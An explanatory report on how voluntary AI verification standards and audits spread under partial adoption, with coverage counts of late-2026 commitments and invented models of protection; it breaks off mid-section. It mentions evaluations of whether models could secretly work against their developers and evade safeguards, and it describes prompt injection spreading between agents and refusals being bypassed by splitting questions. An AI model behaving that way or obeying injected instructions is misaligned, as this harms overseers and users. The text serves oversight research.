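# How AI verification standards spread when only some developers and deployers adopt them

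## What a verification standard is and why AI firms adopt at different times

A verification standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of requirements for an AI system or its maker, with a way for someone other than the maker to check that they are met. Food, aircraft and company accounts have had such standards for decades, but most AI standards are new. They apply to developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use a model in a product, a service or a workplace. Organisations that have submitted to a standard are called adopters, and the rest are non-adopters. In staged adoption, a standard spreads through successive groups of adopters while everyone else carries on without it.

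AI standards are spreading in this way at the end of 2026 partly because few firms have to adopt one. California's governor signed two laws in September that set rules for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer or deployer to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The White House accord that six companies signed the same month is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute for AI auditing, told Fortune (2026) that companies were working out the norms on their own and that nobody forced them to bring in outside experts.

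### One claim, three kinds of evidence

A standard by itself is only a text. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, define standards as rules or characteristics in common and repeated use for products and the processes behind them. They keep this apart from conformity assessment, the work of demonstrating that something fulfils the rules. In food safety, the limit on a contaminant is the standard, and the laboratory test of a batch is part of the conformity assessment. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, makes a similar cut for advanced AI. A standard spells out what counts as safe and secure enough; a company then needs a reason to follow it, and everyone else needs evidence that the company does. (He also remarks that some technical standards sit behind paywalls and few people read them.)

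Evaluation, verification and audit all supply such evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. Verification checks a specific claim. For example, a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, and the verifier confirms or refutes the figure. An audit combines the two, with a qualified outsider who has access to non-public information checking the company's claims and assessing its systems and practices against a standard. California law defines a "covered AI audit" more narrowly, as an examination of only the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

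Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses questions about how to make a virus more contagious.

If the public has only the company's own report, it knows only that the company made the claim, perhaps with a refusal rate. That has some value, because others can later test a precise claim. But Brundage and colleagues point out that published reports rarely give exact test conditions, and outsiders cannot tell whether someone softened or left out bad results. The people who ran the test also work for the company, which wants to release the model.

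If an outside group puts 500 such questions to the public version of the model and counts the refusals, it has carried out an evaluation. This is also a verification if the developer's claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "refuses at least 99% of the questions on this list". The result applies only to those questions, as worded, and to the version that was online that week. It does not show whether the refusals come from the model itself or from a separate filter, or who can switch the filter off.

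An audit would check the claim inside the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", ways in which a correct finding about one component can mislead people about the whole firm, and all four could occur in the virus example. The developer may keep other versions of the model that do answer the questions, such as one tuned for a drug company. An engineer may relax the filter a week after the test. A model that refuses the full question may answer it in harmless-looking pieces over several chats, or while working as an agent that carries out long series of actions with software tools. And a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it with no filter at all. An auditor who can see release records and filter settings and interview staff has a chance of finding these problems, while a tester who can only chat with the model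 mostly does not.

More than one organisation can share the work of verification. According to the compliance firm Schellman (2026), it gathers the audit evidence for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Keeping evaluators independent is harder. They sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the two California laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in this arrangement.

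### Adopter, strictness and part of the business

A verification standard can spread from firm to firm, for example when the largest developers adopt it first and smaller ones follow. A single firm can also adopt it in stages, by accepting a light check this year and a deeper one later, or by applying it to one part of its business and then extending it to the others.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells checks on separate parts of a business. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one scheme that assesses how a company manages the risks of a single product, and another that tests whether a finished application, such as a chatbot, gives correct and consistent answers. BSI also certifies a company's system for managing AI. A bank could therefore hold a certificate for its management system even if nobody outside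 had ever tested its chatbot, so two firms that both count as adopters may have had very different things checked.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed the most detailed scale of verification strictness, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and time and takes fewer of the company's statements on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
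|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; safety documentation, samples of logs, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
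| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates, and the dates for the two upper levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. In the virus example, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model gives useful help. Such an audit can catch basic filter failures and dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests. It will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and it provides little information about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call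 this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's biology tests, confirms that the audited model is the one customers get, and reads the records of the decision to release it. This exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving the auditor.

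AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen, so they would probably notice if the developer had secretly trained a large variant without the refusals. A company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them. AAL-4 addresses even that case. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards, where neither side would accept the other's word.

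The paper's recommendations are modest compared with its full scale. It recommends AAL-1 as the floor for all "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-1 was already the best existing practice when the paper was written, so the floor would require every frontier developer to do what the leading ones had only just begun to do. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and might gain from such a rule, though the case for deeper access does not depend on who makes it. The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy other firms' models, so a hospital that builds on an audited model would still need a standard of its own. Most of the proposal also does not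 apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

### Why AI has no switchover date

The alternative to staged adoption is a switchover date after which everyone must use the new standard. Engineers call this a flag day. A famous one was 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, replaced NCP, the basic rules its computers used to exchange data, with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. NCP could not serve the newer radio and satellite networks.

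The preparation took years. In October 1980, Vint Cerf of DARPA, the defence research agency that funded the network, was already reviewing how to keep electronic mail running through the change, in *Comments on NCP/TCP mail service transition strategy* (Cerf, 1980). *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set out the timetable a year later. Every organisation with a computer on the network had to start work on TCP/IP by January 1982. Most machines were to use it by July, the last conversion was to finish in November, and NCP would go out of service on New Year's Day 1983. Meanwhile, relay machines that ran both protocols would pass mail, files and login sessions between machines that used only one. Even this flag day therefore followed more than a year of mixed operation.

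Postel also estimated the load on the relays during the mixed period. Machines that ran both protocols needed no relay, so he multiplied the number of machines with only NCP by the number with only TCP/IP. He expected 178 NCP-only machines and 2 TCP/IP-only machines in January 1982, a load of 356. By September the figures would be 85 and 45, a load of 3,825, and by the end of December the load would be zero. If the original 200 machines had split evenly, with none able to run both, the load would have been 10,000. Postel called the exercise "rather speculative", but it shows why a staged change can be hardest in the middle and how much it helps to have members that can deal with both sides.

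Several things made it workable to set a single date for switching from NCP to TCP/IP. The network had only 200 to 250 machines. A single agency had sponsored the research, and its parent, the Department of Defense, had adopted TCP/IP for all of the department's packet networks. TCP/IP had already been specified and was running on several kinds of computer. Once NCP was gone, a machine that had not switched could no longer reach the rest.

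Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, but a great many organizations deploy them. These developers and deployers have no common funder, compete with one another and answer to different governments. The verification standard itself is also unfinished. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the slow arrival of AI standards to the lack of an agreed definition of AI, and to a technology that changes fast and differs from one use to the next. The most important factor is probably that missing a deadline doesn't cut a firm off, because its unverified model still works just as well for its users.

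A regulator with power over every operator can take the place of a common funder. The United States, for example, ended analogue television broadcasts by a fixed date, 12 June 2009. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document (Thaler, 2017), includes this example. The European Union has set dates for its own market in the AI Act, but Biometric Update reports that the deadline for a large class of high-risk systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

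Thaler considers a flag day, when everyone switches at once, impractical or even impossible if many parties must change. A plan for a gradual transition should cover six things: what people already use, what each party gains or loses, the phases and the conditions for moving between them, a measure of success, a fallback if the plan fails, and a way to tell everyone about the plan and hear their objections. The advice concerns technical protocols, and Thaler says only that some of it might apply to other transitions.

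The part about incentives seems to apply to AI too. When a change is worthwhile only after many others have made it, each party does best to wait. An early adopter of AI audits pays for the audit and opens its files, but Brundage and colleagues expect the full benefits only with wide participation. Outside pressure also varies between firms. They list government purchasing rules, insurers and investors among the possible sources of demand for standards, and a developer that sells to ministries will face that demand sooner than one that gives away an app.

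Delayed adoption creates risks for everyone else. Thaler warns that a long overlap between an old mechanism and its replacement gives the old one time to spread further, and that attackers can choose the weaker one while both are available. In AI, someone whose request is refused by a verified model can try an unverified one.

If every firm adopted a verification standard on the same date, none would be left outside it. Staggered adoption raises three questions. Does protection spread beyond the first adopters, or does the risk shift to firms that haven't adopted? What makes the next firm join when it could wait? And what do people wrongly infer about uncertified systems once they are used to seeing certificates on others?

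## Count who is covered, and for what

Judging whether a standard protects people beyond its first adopters requires knowing who those adopters are. Press reports usually give the number of companies that signed, such as six or ten, but rarely what they agreed to or how many others could have signed.

A proper coverage count takes six steps:

1. List the actors. Include every developer and deployer that could come under the standard, also those that refused or that nobody asked.
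2. Copy down what each one promised, in the words of the signed text. "Will" and "will aim to" are different promises.
3. Note who checks the promise and what the checker may see.
4. Note the deadline and the penalty. If there is none, write "none", because a blank looks like missing research.
5. Note how far each actor has got: a promise, a contract with an outside evaluator, or a published audit.
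6. Choose the denominator, the total of which the adopters form a share, and name it whenever you quote the share.

### The commitments standing in December 2026

Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino, each should apply four layers of control to its frontier models. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything.

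The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they committed to three steps by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the outside auditor, and announcing how they will introduce their controls. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. The signatories have also yet to agree on common safety standards, so the accord is for now closer to a promise to adopt a verification standard than to a standard itself.

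The White House's list for the December meeting names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but not xAI. Someone who merged the September and December lists without checking would count both companies and get seven signatories.

Press reports gave conflicting numbers for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France's president hosted on 9 November. The figure of seven companies seems to come from the attendance list. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that executives of seven companies took part in the meeting, in person or by video. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) mentions "seven participating companies" right beside the news of the signing, so a reader could easily take them for the signatories.

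Official lists of the signatories name nine or ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) prints the full text with nine company names: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) relays an announcement from the Canadian prime minister's office that lists the same nine plus Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and BetaKit also count ten. Ten is probably right, but a careful record would include the discrepancy.

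The number of countries is less certain. The Canadian list has six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color reported that the leaders of eight countries attended the meeting, and those eight plus France make up the nine on the Dutch list. The Dutch page may therefore have listed everyone at the meeting as a signatory.

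Developers that signed the Paris Call commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut models down, including during training. Their commitment to outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that fits "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. The Call goes further than the accord on publication, since signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and Stanciuc reports that the text has no shared risk limits.

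The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is older and more detailed. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and signing it is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and, with some exceptions, calls for independent outside evaluation of them. The Commission's August 2025 list shows that about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the full code. Companies can join later, so a new count should use the Commission's current list.

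The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still a plan, with three sponsors and no members to count, and nobody has reported a launch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it might set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement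 powers are undecided. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the founders are still looking for a chief executive and considering whether the body should test models itself.

Some developers also let the US government test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already done so with OpenAI and Anthropic (RTTNews, *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, 2026). It is hard for outsiders to assess the rules for these tests because the White House decided in August not to publish its evaluation framework (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

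| Commitment | Who is in | Main promise | Who checks | Deadline | Penalty | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of controls and audits for frontier models | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | 31 December 2026 for the auditor; 31 January 2027 for minimum controls | None | Signed; deadlines still ahead |
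| Paris Call | 9 or 10 companies; 6 or 9 governments | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", be able to shut models down | Independent evaluators, not named | None | None | Signed; open to others |
| EU Code of Practice (list of August 2025) | About two dozen companies in full; xAI in part; Meta refused | Measures on transparency, copyright and safety | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators for the most capable models | Follows the AI Act | Only through the AI Act | In use |
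| Anthropic's evaluator pledge | Anthropic | Permanent employee-level access for outsiders | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | None | None | METR's access has begun |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | OpenAI | Employee-like access for outsiders | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | None | None | Agreements announced; access narrower than the pledge |
| US testing before release | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Let the government test new models | CAISI | Before release | Unclear | In use |
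| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No members; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning it | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Undecided | Planned |

### Promises, contracts and published audits

Fourteen companies, if Sakana AI counts, signed the White House accord or the Paris Call, and in doing so promised some form of outside evaluation. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, and they are also the only two known to have engaged outside evaluators for the new, deeper kind of access. No audit under either agreement has been published yet.

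Both companies made their pledges in September. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that it had picked the consulting firm Accenture as one of them by 19 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and METR's reports should show more clearly how much the team could see.

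OpenAI's pledge is easier to check because more of the terms are public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

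Those four agreements should not all be counted the same way. OpenAI says it "intends" to conduct METR's two assessments and has only "preliminarily agreed" to one of them, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A strict count would list Apollo and Transluce as evaluators under agreement, METR as partly agreed, and Goodfire as a supplier that also publishes some findings.

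Several researchers think the access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve the evaluating team's members and choose which staff they meet. OpenAI told NPR, whose story Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

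Apollo's terms are better than this criticism suggests. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the point another way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Readers should therefore be able to tell where these restrictions limited the assessment. A coverage count would credit OpenAI with the agreements but list the September pledge as not yet fulfilled.

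OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its work under the White House accord, so it may consider the auditor requirement met. No comparable evaluator is publicly known for Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. They may have signed contracts without announcing them, so all four should be recorded as "none known". From January, anyone can ask each company for the auditor's name and the start date.

METR, an outside organization, has reviewed several of the Risk Reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit also investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July, spending six days on site according to Mother Jones, and published their findings. The reviews and the investigation tell outsiders something about the companies, but neither checked a whole set of controls against a published standard. Judged by the accord and the Paris Call,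 there are therefore fourteen promises, two companies with known evaluators, and no published audits.

### A share of what?

Every coverage figure is a weighted share. Give each actor a weight, and a score of 1 if it has adopted the standard and 0 if it has not. Then:

coverage = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of all weights

Giving every developer a weight of 1 gives the share of developers covered, while weighting each developer by its number of users gives the share of use covered.

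Measured coverage can depend more on what is counted than on who adopts the standard. Suppose a market has 40 developers in eight countries, and six developers, all from one country, adopt a standard. They make nine of the ten most capable models and have 900 million of the market's 1.2 billion weekly users. Coverage is then 15% of developers, 75% of users, 90% of top models and 12.5% of countries. All four figures are correct, so a company that wants to look responsible will quote the 90% and a critic will quote the 15%.

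The score can also lie between 0 and 1. xAI signed one of the EU code's three chapters, and METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI will begin with a single training run. Inventing a fraction for these cases, such as one third for xAI, would give false precision. It is better to calculate coverage twice, counting partial adopters first as 0 and then as 1, and report the range.

Ten developers signed the Paris Call, and six signed the White House accord. The accord probably covers more capability, because it includes Google, Meta and xAI alongside the two companies that signed both, while the Call's signatories include several smaller specialists such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. Neither count can yet be converted into a share of all developers, because that requires a full list of the firms that train models, and voluntary commitments only produce lists of those who signed.

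Counting users has the advantage of tracking the people who might be harmed. But many people use more than one system, so adding up the companies' user figures counts them more than once. And a patient whose hospital has built a service on someone else's model may not appear in any developer's figures.

Counting by capability requires deciding which models are capable enough to include. Brundage and colleagues' one-year cut-off for frontier AI would work if the count is made as of a fixed date. The cut-off moves whenever a better model comes out, so a non-adopter that falls behind drops out of the denominator, and coverage rises even though nobody new has adopted the standard. That increase is misleading unless the newest models are the only dangerous ones.

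The number of countries that sign is a poor measure of coverage here, because most countries have no frontier developer to bind. The six or nine governments behind the Paris Call are 3% or 5% of the 193 members of the United Nations, but it matters more that neither the United States nor China signed, as BetaKit points out. Computing power would be a better measure of who could build dangerous models, but Anthropic says information about its computing is too commercially valuable to share publicly.

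Chinese developers are the largest gap. None has signed the accord, and none appears on either list for the Paris Call or on the EU code's list of August 2025. Zhipu AI, from Beijing, did join a pledge by sixteen companies in May 2024. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the companies promised to assess their frontier models, set limits on acceptable risk and not deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce. A capability count that covers only American and European models will look much better than a worldwide one, so its label should give the region.

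Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are among both signers and non-signers. Mistral AI signed the Paris Call, and Meta, which has released many open models, signed the accord. Their signatures cover what they do themselves. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, a risk that the Paris Call's signatories expressly acknowledge. A count of users should therefore leave out people using downloaded copies, or list them separately as unknown.

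Small developers may not know whether they are covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that in August, companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit models to the federal testing programme. Some feared that customers would switch to government-approved closed models. These companies have not refused testing, so the count should list "refused", "not eligible" and "eligibility unknown" separately.

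The count also has to track each standard separately. In September, the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, yet Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later. Meta signed the accord but refused the EU code. Each company is an adopter on one list and a non-adopter on another, so a single tally of "responsible" companies would misclassify both.

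### Deployers barely appear

Some signatories, such as Microsoft, also deploy AI on a large scale. But none of these commitments lists the banks, hospitals, schools and public offices that use AI, so a count of deployers has to start from other sources.

One way to start is to count certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Both developers and deployers can be certified. The International Organization for Standardization does not issue certificates itself, so anyone counting them has to collect them from many issuers. The total would still mix developers with deployers. It would also count organisations, although the risk lies in particular uses of AI. A hospital's certificate, for example, might cover its appointment system but not the software that reads scans. Like the management certificates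 that BSI sells, these certificates would not show that anyone had tested the AI itself.

The data are so thin that the honest figure for deployer coverage in December 2026 is "unknown", even for this one certificate.

A regulator could get a usable estimate fairly cheaply by surveying one sector at a time. A health authority, for example, could draw 200 hospitals at random from its register and ask each for its certificate, including which part of the business the certificate covers and when it expires. If ten hospitals can show a valid certificate that covers the AI they use on patients, the estimate is 5%, with the usual margin of error giving a range of roughly 2% to 8%. That is precise enough to distinguish a sector where almost nobody has adopted from one where half have, and the authority can repeat the survey every year. The register also gives the total number of hospitals, while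 the lists of AI developers provide no equivalent total.

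## Estimate how much protection partial adoption gives

How much harm a standard prevents depends on how the harm comes about, so covering 80% of a market will not usually prevent 80% of the harm. A faulty system may hurt only its own users, or do damage only when it deals with another system. Harm may also spread from one system to the next, or come from a disaster at one developer that is big enough to hit everybody. The table shows the effect of 50% and 80% coverage in each of these four cases. The figures in the table and in the worked examples for each case are invented.

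| How the harm arises | Rule | At 50% coverage | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system harms its own users | Protection equals coverage | 50% of harm prevented | 80% of harm prevented |
| Two systems deal with each other, and both must be verified | Protection is the square of coverage | 25% of exchanges protected | 64% of exchanges protected |
| Compromise spreads between systems | Spread dies out above a threshold, here 83% | Each compromised system compromises 1.8 more | Each compromises 1.08 more |
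| One failure anywhere harms everyone | Combine the risks of all developers | Yearly risk falls from 40.1% to 26.4% | Yearly risk falls from 40.1% to 16.7% |

### Harm to a system's own users

Take chatbots that tell people the wrong dose of a medicine. Verifying one of them protects the people who use it, whatever other developers do. The harm that remains is

remaining harm = H × (1 − e × c)

where H is the harm without any verification, c is coverage, and e is the effectiveness of verification, meaning the share of harm that it prevents in the systems it covers. With 1,000 dosing errors a year, coverage of 75% and effectiveness of 80%, the standard prevents 600 errors and leaves 400. Protection equals coverage only if verification is perfect (e = 1).

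Coverage in this formula has to mean adopters' share of harm, which a list of signatories doesn't show. In the earlier example of a market with 40 developers, the six adopters made up 15% of developers but had 75% of users. Using the 15% figure would give an estimate of only 120 errors prevented. The share of users is a better guess, but it can also mislead. If the adopters were already careful and caused only half of the errors, the standard prevents 400 errors, not the 600 estimated from their share of users. Careful firms may well join first because the standard requires the fewest changes from them, so estimates based on users will tend to be too high. Recording error rates before anyone adopts the standard corrects for this.

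### Exchanges in which both sides must be verified

Suppose one company's AI agent books freight with another company's agent, and the booking is safe only if neither agent leaks data or obeys forged instructions. If a share c of agents is verified and companies meet at random, the chance that both agents are verified is c². Coverage of 50% therefore protects 25% of bookings, and coverage of 80% protects 64%.

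Most of the benefit comes late in adoption. Going from no coverage to 10% protects 1% of bookings, while going from 80% to 90% protects another 17% of bookings. Anyone who evaluates such a standard in its first year will find almost no benefit and may conclude that it doesn't work. Longer chains get less protection from the same coverage. If five agents handle a job in turn and all five must be verified, 80% coverage protects only 33% of jobs.

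Companies don't really pick partners at random, which can help a good deal. Let a be the share of their exchanges that adopters keep among themselves, with the rest going to random partners. Then

protected share = c × (a + (1 − a) × c)

At 50% coverage and a = 60%, the standard protects 40% of exchanges, up from 25%. A group of hospitals that exchange data mainly with one another could be well protected even if national coverage were very low.

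Protection also depends on whether both sides of an exchange must be verified. One verified side may be enough if a careful receiving agent can catch every bad instruction by itself and a careful sender never issues a harmful one. An exchange is then unprotected only when both sides are unverified, so the protected share is 1 − (1 − c)², or 75% at 50% coverage. That is three times the share protected at the same coverage when both sides must be verified, so designers should find out early which of the two formulas applies to their standard.

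### Compromise that spreads

An agent that reads a poisoned document may copy the hidden instructions into its own messages, and agents that read those messages may do the same. Epidemiologists use a simple calculation for infections that works here too. Let R be the number of further systems that each compromised system would compromise if none were verified. With coverage c, a share c of the targets is verified, and verification stops a share e of the attacks on those. Each compromised system then compromises

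R × (1 − e × c)

others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1. Solving for c gives the herd-immunity threshold:

c > (1 − 1/R) / e

For R = 3 and e = 0.8, the coverage threshold is (1 − 1/3) / 0.8, or 83%. At 50% coverage, each compromised system compromises 1.8 others, so an outbreak that starts with one system reaches more than 350 in the tenth round of spread alone. At 90% coverage, each compromises only 0.84 others, and the outbreak ends after reaching about six systems on average. If e is 0.8 and R is above 5, the threshold exceeds 100%, so even full coverage isn't enough without better verification or fewer connections.

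R would be hard to estimate for AI agents and would change whenever developers connected them in a new way, so the 83% is an illustration rather than a target.

Even with the right R, the threshold can be badly wrong because it assumes random contact. Suppose 850 of 1,000 systems are verified. This 85% coverage is above the threshold, and with random contact each compromised system would compromise 0.96 others. But if the 150 unverified systems all run on one cheap platform and 80% of their contacts are with one another, each compromised system on the platform compromises 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 others there, so the attack spreads through the platform despite the high overall coverage. The other 20% of contacts reach verified systems, where one attack in five gets through. If all 150 unverified systems are compromised, about 18 verified ones will be too.

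Non-adopters in AI are likely to cluster in this way, because firms in the same country or sector, or with the same supplier, often share reasons not to adopt. A regulator who relies on herd immunity should therefore calculate coverage for each cluster and look at the lowest figure. Average coverage also doesn't show which systems have unusually many contacts. A single unverified platform that interacts with thousands of agents can keep an outbreak going.

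The same spillovers affect whether firms adopt at all. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) show this with airlines that can pay to scan the bags they check in but accept transferred bags without rescanning them. In their example with two airlines, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and scanning costs 185. An airline that doesn't scan has a 20% chance of this loss from its own bags. If the other airline doesn't scan, its transferred bags add a 10% chance, whether or not the first airline scans. Scanning therefore saves an expected 200 if the other airline also scans, which is more than it costs, but only 180 if the other doesn't, because a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines scanning, at a cost of 185 each, and neither scanning, at an expected loss of 280 each, are therefore both stable outcomes.

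Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect, because a bomb explodes only once but a virus can reach every machine. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, with the same figures, an owner would pay up to 200 for protection if everyone else had it, at most 77 if nine other machines were unprotected, and about 1 if 49 were.

With vaccination, by contrast, people have less reason to get the vaccine as more of the others have had it. Kunreuther and Heal therefore expect a stable mixture of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which can fall short of the herd-immunity threshold. The incentives differ because a vaccine protects against infection from anyone, whereas the airline's scanner doesn't screen transferred bags.

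Whoever forecasts coverage for an AI standard therefore has to ask whether a verified agent is also safe from bad messages sent by partners it trusts. If it is not, 50% coverage is probably unstable, and adoption will either take off or collapse. If it is, adoption may stall partway. (Real firms have different costs, so even a standard of the airline type can settle with some firms in and others out.)

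### One failure that harms everyone

Some AI disasters would not stop at the developer's own customers, for example if a thief used a stolen model to design a pandemic virus. Economists call safety of this sort a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper of 1983, writes the rule as

X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what member i of a community contributes and X is the level of safety that everybody gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares it to a city wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest stretch. If that were the whole story, verifying eight out of ten developers would achieve nothing.

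Varian also shows that when safety depends on the member who does the least, nobody gains by doing more than that member. Safety therefore settles at the level that suits the member with the least to gain relative to cost. Group size makes no difference if members are identical, but if their costs differ, a larger group does worse because it is more likely to include somebody very reluctant.

Most real risks are less strict than this. Hirshleifer allows for cases in between, where the lowest contribution counts most but the others count too, and a calculation with probabilities is usually of that sort. Take ten developers, each with a 5% chance of causing a global disaster in a given year if unverified and a 1% chance if verified. With k adopters, the chance of at least one disaster is

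1 − 0.99^k × 0.95^(10 − k)

The last column of the table adds leakage. Here we assume that activity moves from adopters to the remaining developers and doubles the risk at each of those developers to 10%.

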